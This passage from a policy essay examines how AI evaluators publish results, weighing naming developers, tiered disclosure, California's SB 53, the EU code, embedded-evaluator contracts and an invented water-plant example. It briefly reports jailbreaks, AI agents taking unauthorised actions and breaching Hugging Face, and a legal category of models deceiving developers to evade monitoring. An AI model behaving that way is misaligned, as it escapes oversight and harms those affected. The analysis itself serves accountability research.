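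Little of this carries over to AI safety. The argument depends on society gaining when a weak bank survives, because bank failures spread. A hospital and its patients gain nothing when the hospital mistakes an unsafe chatbot for a safe one and buys it. The model also treats the banks' assets as fixed, whereas the main purpose of naming an AI developer is to make it improve its product.

The argument fits better when an evaluator names an AI model whose safeguards have a serious hole, because attackers may exploit the hole before the developer can repair it. But that is a reason to delay the name, usually only until the repair is ready.

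### Governments acting on findings about a model

Developers worry about bad publicity and also about governments, which can use a result as grounds for an investigation or a ban. Three cases show quite different links between publishing a result and the pressure that followed.

In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about an informal test that asked six chatbots to rank the last five US presidents on antisemitism. Three chatbots had placed Donald Trump last. Bailey demanded internal records and suggested that the companies might have misled consumers. Microsoft received a letter although its chatbot had reportedly declined to give a ranking. Publishing the results with names clearly mattered, since the letters were based on the published answers. The targeting was unfair because answers to one question of opinion are very weak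 evidence of deception.

DeepSeek's case is less clear. In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of the Chinese company's models. Under a common jailbreaking technique, one of them complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models tested. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the evaluation to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. But Texas had banned DeepSeek from state devices that January, so the pressure had begun months before the evaluation. Buyers should also know about an 86-point gap, whatever Lutnick's motives. It is fair to question the center's independence, because it is part of a government that openly wants American models to win. The best way to address that concern is to publish the methods in detail.

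#### The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, with safeguards meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. Within days, according to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model under an export-control directive that cited national security. The restrictions also covered the more powerful Mythos 5. News reports describe the order as a ban on foreign users, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone.

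The government said somebody could get past the safeguards. Anthropic called the problem a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak. NDTV reported that the ban began on 12 June and ended on 30 June. ITPro reported that by then Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access to its models.

None of these accounts links the order to a published evaluation. The government acted on its own claim about a jailbreak. Officials already knew which model was involved, so replacing Anthropic's name with "Model A" in a public report would not have protected the company.

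OpenAI was affected too. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, so that officials could assess what it could do. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. The government had apparently become worried about the cyber abilities of the strongest models, whoever made them, and Anthropic released the first of these.

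### The UK institute's access in September 2026

Evaluators that test models before release usually depend on developers' goodwill. If a developer withdraws access after a critical report, other evaluators may hesitate to publish developers' names. Events in September 2026 at first looked like an example of this.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving UK AISI access beforehand. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time the institute had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. Shortly before, the institute had published a report on unauthorised actions that agents took during a cybersecurity test, and it attributed most of those actions to Mythos 5. Readers could easily conclude that Anthropic was punishing the institute for the report.

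The evidence suggests that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1 because it is outside the US, not because it published the critical report. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had made clear at the time that no organisation outside the US had access to the model. Other foreign evaluators were also excluded, though they had not published the report.

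Three weeks later, on 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official said the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

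Neither company had confirmed the request when ITPro published its story. UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in late August. That is hard to reconcile with a strict ban on foreign testing, although US officials may have finished their own tests first. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had declined to publish its AI security framework, so outsiders can't compare the official's explanation with the written rules. UK officials told the Financial Times that they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies.

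Nobody has produced evidence that the critical report made Anthropic less inclined to argue for the institute's access, though it remains possible. Semafor also reports that on 9 September Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to another evaluator that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. A company trying to avoid embarrassing findings would have been unlikely to choose that evaluator.

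### Would anonymity keep developers cooperating?

Supporters of anonymity argue that developers will stop cooperating if evaluators publish poor results under their names. The two rankings offer limited support for this. Anthropic and Mistral stopped preparing transparency reports, and xAI stopped answering the safety survey. But most companies that had received public scores, including some with poor ones, kept taking part, and those that stopped may have had other reasons. Researchers also don't know about developers who privately refused a test because they feared a named result.

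A developer's refusal to cooperate matters more for some evaluations than for others. A university group that tests chatbots already on sale needs only an account, so it can name developers without their consent and loses little if they are annoyed. An institute that wants to examine an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards switched off, has to ask the developer for access. It therefore has more reason to offer anonymity, at least until the model is on sale, and it can still report the full result to the authorities in confidence.

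The argument against anonymity is that it protects developers with poor products from their own customers. In the short run it clearly does, as with the developer of the weaker of the two unnamed systems in UK AISI's safeguards comparison. Anonymity also denies the developer of the stronger system credit for its work. Credit may matter as much as shame if Wan and colleagues are right that large companies lack a reason to do better than average.

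Whether naming developers improves their products in the long run is less certain. The face analysis audit suggests that it can when the fault is specific, engineers know how to fix it and several competitors have it. Telling a company to reduce its errors on darker-skinned women gives its engineers a clear task, while an overall safety grade of D+ does not. Companies can also raise such a grade partly by publishing more documents.

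Evaluators can reduce the advantage of refusing to take part. Both rankings include grades for companies that don't reply, based on public information. An evaluator that needs private access can't do that, but it could list the developers who declined beside those who took part. The list should include the reason where the evaluator knows it. In September 2026, an entry reading only "Anthropic: declined" would have made the company look responsible for what seems to have been a US government decision.

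## Giving the public, the developer and the regulator different reports

Under tiered disclosure, an evaluator gives different audiences different levels of detail about the same result. For example, it can tell officials which developer did badly without telling the public. Supporters hope that those officials can then hold the developer to account.

Government institutes have not settled how the tiers should work. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, their international network still listed what to share and what to withhold as an open question after a 2025 meeting in San Diego. Canada's institute then wrote the network's post on disclosure, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes as a case for maximum transparency.

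### The Canadian institute's three audiences

The AAIMES Network post separates the public, trusted bodies and the companies that own the tested systems.

| Audience | What it should receive | What the evaluator might hold back |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The test's purpose and method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest | Jailbreak methods, dangerous test items and part of the test set |
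| Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent oversight bodies | More sensitive material under suitable controls, which can include jailbreak methods | Anything they have no legitimate need to know |
| Developers or system owners | Detailed findings, including vulnerabilities | Held-out items that they could train on |

The post lists the tested model's identity among the things evaluators should disclose by default. The institute designed its tiers to keep dangerous details from attackers, not to hide companies' names from customers. An evaluator can use the same tiers to withhold names, but it needs a separate reason.

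### When a private finding becomes public

Suppose an evaluator finds a prompt that makes Cedar's medical chatbot recommend lethal drug combinations. Cedar's engineers need the prompt, the transcripts, the model version and the share of attempts that worked. A medicines regulator needs Cedar's name, the product, the severity of the problem and the date the evaluator warned Cedar, but can usually judge the urgency without the prompt. The evaluator should send both reports on the same day, because otherwise Cedar could dispute the finding for weeks before any official knew about it.

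The public report might say only that one of three medical chatbots failed and that its developer and a regulator have the details. Hospitals that use the failed chatbot would not know that the warning concerns them, so the evaluator also needs a rule for when to name the developer publicly.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, follows a well-tested rule in software security. It gives the maker 90 days to repair a flaw, then publishes the details even if the maker has done nothing. The deadline falls to 7 days if attackers are already using the flaw. In 2025 the team began a trial in which it announces the company, the product and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw, but withholds the technical details. This gives customers an early warning while revealing little about how to exploit the flaw.

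An AI evaluator could copy most of this. But a jailbreak may take longer to fix than an ordinary bug, so publishing the prompt after 90 days could help attackers exploit a product that nobody knows how to fix. The evaluator could instead publish the name and the severity at the deadline and keep the prompt secret. It could publish earlier if the flaw hurts somebody or if Cedar advertises that the chatbot passed. Both sides should agree on the rule before testing starts, while neither knows the result.

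The evaluator also has to stop information leaking from one tier to another. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models, sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename. Staff say "playful-panda lab" instead of the developer's name, even when everyone in the room knows it. In its policy, METR also warns staff against confirming that they don't have access to a model, since a few denials would soon reveal which one they have.

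### California's SB 53

California has written tiered reporting into law with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A company must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an authority that can respond, such as the police, within 24 hours.

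These reports identify the company, but the state's public records law does not apply to them, so a journalist cannot request a copy. The office may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027 it must also produce an annual report with only anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. It is too early to judge how informative that report will be.

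It may contain very few incidents. The law counts four kinds:

- somebody gets at a model's weights without authorisation, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm (the law defines such a risk by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident)
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
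- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

An agent that broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone might fit none of these. If the first report counts only one incident, and one company has been in the news all year for losing control of its agents, readers will assume, perhaps wrongly, that the incident was that company's. Statistical offices use rules that set a minimum number of companies for a published figure, but the law has no such requirement.

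SB 53 also requires companies to publish transparency reports on new models under their own names, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework as well. Companies may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The larger companies must also send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

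Confidential reporting does not stop a state from acting publicly. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". ITPro does not name the law behind the suit, so the suit is weak evidence about SB 53. It does show how quickly incidents that would be counted in an anonymous total can be publicly linked to one company.

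### The EU code of practice

The EU gives its regulator more detail than California does, and it still names the developer in what the public sees. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs the safety chapter sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of its most powerful models by the time the model goes on sale. The report covers the model's risks, test results and safeguards, and the developer may redact only what national security law requires.

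Developers also promise to publish a summary where the public needs one to assess or reduce serious risks. The summary describes the results and safeguards in broad terms and leaves out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken the safeguards. A developer does not have to publish one for a model that is at least as safe as one it has already assessed.

This avoids re-identification, since the company publishes the summary about its own model. But the company also writes the summary and is the first to judge whether the public needs it. A reader who finds no summary can't tell whether the model was harmless or the company interpreted its promise narrowly. The AI Office could remove that doubt by listing the models for which it holds a full report and marking those without a public summary.

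Developers report serious incidents to the AI Office on a stricter timetable than California's. They have 2 days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The code does not require a public version of these reports.

Most leading Western developers signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, so Meta must obey the Act but never promised to publish the summaries. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, have a model evaluated, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

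### Why aviation's anonymous reports work

People who want companies to report AI incidents anonymously often point to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started collecting confidential reports in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976, NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has run the system with FAA funding.

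A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic fills in a form describing what went wrong. The form has a detachable strip for the person's name and contact details. NASA's analysts read the account and may call the reporter with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date and mail it back, so the reporter has proof of filing and NASA no longer has the name. Before adding the account to a public database, they remove the names of people and companies and delete or make vague any dates, times and other details that could reveal who wrote it.

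The FAA may not use a report to discipline the person who filed it. If it learns of the mistake in some other way, it can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension for a person who:

- filed the report within 10 days
- broke the rule by accident
- has had no violation in the previous five years
- did not show a lack of competence to fly

The system excludes accidents and crimes. NASA sends those reports on to investigators with the names attached.

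The incident reporting system for pilots would be hard to copy for AI companies. Removing a name and a date usually hides a pilot among hundreds of thousands, but with only eight AI developers, readers could usually still work out which one filed the report. AI incidents also often result from company decisions about safeguards, staffing or release dates, rather than from a personal slip such as mishearing an altitude. If regulators waived penalties for any company that filed a form within ten days, a company could take a deliberate risk and then avoid the fine by reporting the incident.

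After a serious plane crash, government investigators publish a report that identifies the airline and the aircraft, so accountability in aviation does not depend on anonymous reports. The anonymous database adds near misses that investigators would otherwise never hear about. Because filing is voluntary, nobody can use the database to work out how often a mistake happens.

The pilot's closest equivalent in AI is an engineer who notices something wrong. Under SB 53, developers may not punish employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and the larger developers must set up an anonymous internal channel. One arrangement at OpenAI is less protective. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that when an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the evaluators from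 Apollo Research, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would probably discourage employees from reporting problems, just as pilots would be reluctant to use NASA's system if NASA had to contact their airline first.

### Who decides what an evaluator may publish

Evaluators who work inside a company need a contract that gives them the right to publish. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reports that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies were worried that evaluators would carry trade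 secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table draws on CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo's terms as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi.

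| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for misbehaviour |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
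| Veto | None over findings | OpenAI cannot redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Transluce has editorial control, but can publish nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether it thinks they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

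METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of the three, but Anthropic does not offer it to every evaluator. Anthropic has three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is at that level. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR was the only evaluator at the top level. Anthropic decides when an evaluator moves up, so it can still block newcomers from publishing.

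OpenAI's other two agreements are also limited. METR will look for misbehaviour in a single large training run, and has only a preliminary agreement with OpenAI to also assess its monitoring. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings.

Apollo can publish what it learns from conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This would apply, for example, if an employee said that a team had skipped a safety check. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

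OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company's principles from September already included time to fix problems before a report came out. A delay is reasonable for a security hole but harder to justify for a finding about the company's habits, which no attacker could exploit. CNA's account of Anthropic's terms mentions no right to a delay, and METR published an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, a week after its staff finished work there.

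Critics have focused on the gap between OpenAI's agreements and the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told WXPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual evaluators and chooses which staff they may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Transluce itself confirms that OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told WXPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also says there are no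 standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

The scope of evaluators' access matters as much as whether the developer can veto publication. A company risks little by letting evaluators publish everything they find about one training run if the worst behaviour happened in another. Transluce will report which access it asked for and which requests OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know what it wanted to examine.

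### An authority that cannot act

Tiered disclosure does not hold a developer to account if the officials who learn its name have no power over it. UK AISI knows which developer's safeguards its experts defeated in 10 minutes, but it is not a regulator and cannot order the developer to fix them. California's Office of Emergency Services can receive an incident report and pass it on, but SB 53 does not let it take a model off the market. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the larger developers, but only for failing to publish, to report or to follow their own frameworks. A company that reported a dangerous model on time and followed its framework would have complied.

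Transluce's agreement has a different kind of private tier, in which its unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can also hear disputes about redactions. OpenAI has said that the committee can delay a model's release, which UK AISI cannot do. But the committee is part of the organisation that controls OpenAI, and it does not have to tell the public what it does with the findings.

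An evaluator can expose this weakness without naming the developer. In the public report, the evaluator should state which authority received the named findings, when it received them, what it has the power to order and whether it has replied. If the authority can only offer advice, readers will then see how little protection the private tier provides.

### Redactions that readers cannot see

The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring of its agents between 21 July and 11 August 2026. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and that the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. Readers of such a summary can't tell whether something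 important has been removed.

Visible redactions are better because readers know how much they are taking on trust, but they can still remove most of the evidence readers would need to check a conclusion. After eleven weeks of work and interviews with about fifteen employees, METR concluded in its November assessment that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

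Differences in wording between two versions of a report can mislead readers as well. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was consistent with the private estimate but gave a more reassuring impression.

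Evaluators can protect readers with a redaction log. The log would record where each cut was made, how long it was, what type of information it removed, who asked for it and whether the evaluator agreed. The evaluator should also say whether a reader with the full text would reach a different conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* does part of this. METR had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of its February 2026 risk report, and METR tries to mark each place where such non-public evidence influenced its view.

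### Developers who withdraw

A developer that sees its results privately may try to withdraw from the study before publication. If the report gives only industry-wide figures, readers may never notice that a company has withdrawn.

Suppose eight developers take a test and their chatbots give dangerous answers 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 14 and 22 percent of the time, an average of 8 percent. The two developers with the highest rates withdraw after reading their private reports. The other six average 4.7 percent, and the highest published rate falls from 22 percent to 8. If the previous year's report had included all eight with the same scores, the industry would appear to have cut dangerous answers by 42 percent, although no chatbot had changed. An evaluator can avoid that mistake by comparing only the developers who appear in both years.

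The report should also state how many developers the evaluator invited, how many started, how many withdrew, and whether those that withdrew had already seen their scores. With those numbers, readers can work out how wrong the average might be. The six published rates add up to 28. The two missing ones could each be anything from 0 to 100, so the average for all eight lies between 3.5 and 28.5 percent. The report should print that range because it shows that the results can't support a headline about a safe industry.

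Publishing the number of withdrawals can expose who withdrew. If a report says that two of eight invited companies withdrew, and six companies announce that they took part, readers will soon suspect the other two. The evaluator can reduce the problem by allowing withdrawals only before it sends out any scores. Some companies will then refuse to start, and they may be the ones that expect to do badly, so readers still need to know how many were invited.

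A company can also keep a result out of the public record without leaving the study. Transluce is not allowed to publish findings about OpenAI's internal-only models. If one of them does badly and OpenAI decides not to release it, the public record will cover only the models that reached customers. A safety test should keep a bad model off the market, but employees and automated agents may still use it inside the company. If the contract allows, Transluce could publish how many models it tested and how many it was free to report on.

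If developers agree at the start that the regulator's private report will include every named result, even those of companies that later withdraw, the regulator can compare the public average with the average of all results. It could then announce that the public average is too low without saying whose scores are missing.

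## A worked example: preparing one set of results for publication

The institute, companies, products and results in this example are invented. The Northgate Institute, a public body, tests AI assistants that advise staff at water treatment plants. Four developers sell such assistants. Kestrel sells two, and Linnet, Merlin and Plover sell one each. Northgate asks all five the same 300 private questions about equipment faults and chemical doses.

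| Model | Correct answers out of 300 | Score | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel Pro | 243 | 81 percent | 76 to 85 |
| Kestrel Mini | 237 | 79 percent | 74 to 83 |
| Linnet | 234 | 78 percent | 73 to 82 |
| Merlin | 186 | 62 percent | 56 to 67 |
| Plover | 132 | 44 percent | 38 to 50 |

In a separate test of safeguards, Northgate finds a prompt that gets Linnet's assistant to explain how to disable a plant's safety alarms. The prompt works in 18 of 20 attempts, and Linnet has no fix yet.

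### The purpose

Northgate should decide what its report is for before anyone sees the scores, because a developer that knows its score will argue for whichever format makes it look best. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators that the purpose shapes every later decision, including how they report results. In its ARIA programme, NIST decides in advance how much it will publish about each evaluation and lets participants enter anonymously.

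Ministers have asked Northgate whether plant staff can safely follow an assistant's advice without checking it. Northgate decides beforehand that a model must answer at least 95 percent of the questions correctly. No model comes close, so the main finding applies to every product and Northgate can publish it without names.

### The test

Northgate wrote 400 questions and chose 300 at random to score the models. It publishes the other 100 with their answers, so plant managers can see what the models had to do. It also publishes the marking rubric, the model settings and an account of how engineers checked the questions. In later years it can compare each model's scores on the two sets.

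### The scores

Kestrel will want to advertise first place, so Northgate checks whether its 3-point lead over Linnet means anything. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.81 × 0.19 + 0.78 × 0.22)/300] = 0.033, or 3.3 points.

The lead is smaller than its standard error. Two equally good models would score at least 3 points apart about 36 percent of the time.

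When models answer the same questions, Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the difference between their scores on each question. Suppose Kestrel Pro was right and Linnet wrong on 27 questions, and the reverse on 18. The standard error is then √(45 − 9²/300)/300, or 2.2 points. The 3-point lead is still only 1.3 standard errors, which is weak evidence. The uncertainty is larger if several questions describe the same broken pump.

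Five models also make ten pairs, and the more pairs Northgate compares, the more likely it is that two models will appear to differ by luck. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can apply Holm's correction to all ten. To pass, the most convincing difference must have had less than a 0.5 percent chance of arising by luck, the next less than 0.56 percent, and so on. The seven pairs that include Merlin or Plover pass easily, but the three pairs among the top three models fail.

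Northgate would need a much bigger test to tell the models apart. By the usual formula, it would need about 2,800 questions to detect a true 3-point gap four times in five. With 300 questions, the gap would have to be about 9 points to be detected that often. If the models' answers overlapped as much as in the question-by-question example, about 1,300 questions would be enough to detect the 3-point gap.

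Northgate therefore reports three bands, with boundaries at 70 and 50 percent that it chose before testing. The top three models share a band. *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a similar report from MLCommons, gives grades without naming the systems. Three systems earned "Very Good" and none earned "Excellent".

### The names

Northgate leaves out the names because ministers don't need them to answer their question. But an early draft describes the model in the middle band as "open weights". Anyone who buys software for water plants knows that four companies sell these assistants and that only Merlin lets customers download the weights. Those two words would let such a reader narrow the candidates from five to one, so Northgate deletes them.

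Readers could identify Kestrel just as surely from a statement that one developer entered two models and both reached the top band, so Northgate deletes that too. It then asks an outsider to try to trace what remains to specific developers.

A remote plant with a poor internet connection may need a model that runs on its own computers. Dropping "open weights" keeps the plant's manager from learning how the only such model did. If three developers had entered open models, Northgate could have reported that group's results with much less risk.

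### The three reports

Northgate sends the private reports on 3 March and publishes its notice a week later.

**Public notice**

> Northgate tested five AI assistants from four developers on 300 private questions about running water treatment plants. Three got at least 70 percent right, one got 50 to 69 percent, and one got under 50. The test cannot show which of the top three is best. None reached the 95 percent that Northgate requires for use without human checks. One assistant has an unfixed safeguard failure. Its developer and the water regulator, which can order plants to stop using a product, have had the details since 3 March. Until Northgate's next update, on 2 April, plants should keep every AI assistant disconnected from alarms and controls.

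**Report to Linnet**

> Your assistant got 234 of 300 questions right, or 78 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 73 to 82. It did worst on pump faults. In a separate test, one prompt got it to give instructions for disabling safety alarms in 18 of 20 attempts. Northgate encloses the prompt, the transcripts and the model settings, but no scored questions. Please confirm receipt within two days. Northgate will test any fix you send. If the prompt still works on 2 April, Northgate may publish your name and the severity of the failure, but will not publish the prompt.

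**Report to the water regulator**

> Kestrel Pro scored 81 percent, Kestrel Mini 79, Linnet 78, Merlin 62 and Plover 44. The order of the first three should not be treated as meaningful. Linnet's assistant will explain how to disable safety alarms. The method takes one prompt and no special skill, and it failed on the other four assistants. Northgate knows of 12 plants that use Linnet. Linnet received the prompt today. Northgate would like to know by 10 March whether you will act.

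The public notice gives Kestrel, Merlin and Plover each a reason to announce that the safeguard failure isn't theirs, which they know from their own reports. Once all three have done so, everyone will know it is Linnet's. The testing agreement should therefore bar participants from commenting on an unfixed failure before the deadline. Northgate could instead withhold the notice until then, but plants would have no reason to disconnect their assistants in the meantime.

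The US government's voluntary testing scheme is far more secretive. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release results or even say who took part. Northgate's readers at least know how many products had problems, who has the names and when to expect more information.

### What would trigger fuller disclosure

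Northgate wrote its conditions for naming Linnet into the testing agreement. It will consider naming Linnet on 2 April if the failure remains, within 7 days if attackers are already using the prompt, and immediately if Linnet advertises that its safeguards passed.

The 30-day deadline follows recent practice in software security. Under Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), other software makers will have 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws that Anthropic reports to them, and 45 days for lesser ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that this applies from January 2027, and that Google's Project Zero will cut its 90-day deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's reason is that when one AI model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely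 to find it too, so keeping it secret gives less time to fix it.

Northgate also needs a plan in case Linnet doesn't reply. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, with evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. It also reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reward programmes for jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction bar participants from disclosing their findings without permission. Northgate should get a named contact at each company, and a written right to inform the regulator, before it starts testing. If it hears nothing for 15 days, it could take the case to an outside coordinator, as Anthropic plans to do with software flaws.

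### If the purpose changes

| Purpose | Names | Scores | Unfixed safeguard failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell ministers whether any product is reliable enough | Unnecessary | Number of models in each band | Mention that it exists and give a date for an update |
| Help other evaluators improve their tests | Labels are usually enough | Results under different settings | Describe the testing method only if this is safe |
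| Help buyers choose | Necessary | Each model's score and interval, with ties marked | Hold back the guide until the fix or the deadline |
| Warn about a serious danger | Necessary once the warning is public | Unnecessary | Give the severity and precautions, but not the prompt |

#### A guide for buyers

A plant manager who reads that one of five assistants scored under 50 percent needs to know that it is Plover's to avoid it. In a buyers' guide, Northgate would therefore name all five, print their scores and intervals, and list Kestrel Pro, Kestrel Mini and Linnet as tied for first. It would also give each product's version and test date. Merlin could now have the "open weights" label, which buyers would find useful.

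The guide needs a warning about how far the results apply. NIST's *AITE FAQ* tells readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, and adds that NIST doesn't endorse products. Northgate's questions cover faults and chemical doses, so they can't show which assistant writes the best maintenance schedule.

If Northgate listed Linnet as joint first without mentioning its safeguard failure, it would be recommending a product it knew to be dangerous. If it printed safeguard results for the other four and left Linnet's blank, readers would guess why. Northgate should therefore hold back the whole guide until the failure is fixed or the deadline passes.

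The guide would also reveal which models were in each band of the earlier notice, so if Northgate plans to publish both, it has to tell the developers before they agree to the test.

#### A serious danger that remains unfixed

Suppose the prompt still works on 2 April. The best reason to name Linnet is that the 12 plants using its assistant could disconnect it, while plants using the other assistants could stop taking unnecessary precautions. The regulator could warn the 12 privately, but Northgate may not know about every customer. Naming Linnet also gives it a reason to hurry. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say developers dispute how severe jailbreaks are, set their own timetables for fixing them and don't guarantee they will act.

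Northgate can name Linnet without publishing the method. FAR.AI, the nonprofit that Gleave leads, already names models in a public ranking of safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably.

The first argument against naming the product is that attackers would learn which one to try. A customer can disconnect an assistant in an hour, but one who misses the announcement would be in more danger than before. A deadline can also lead to a crude repair. For example, Linnet could block every question about alarms by 2 April, leaving operators with a faulty alarm without help.

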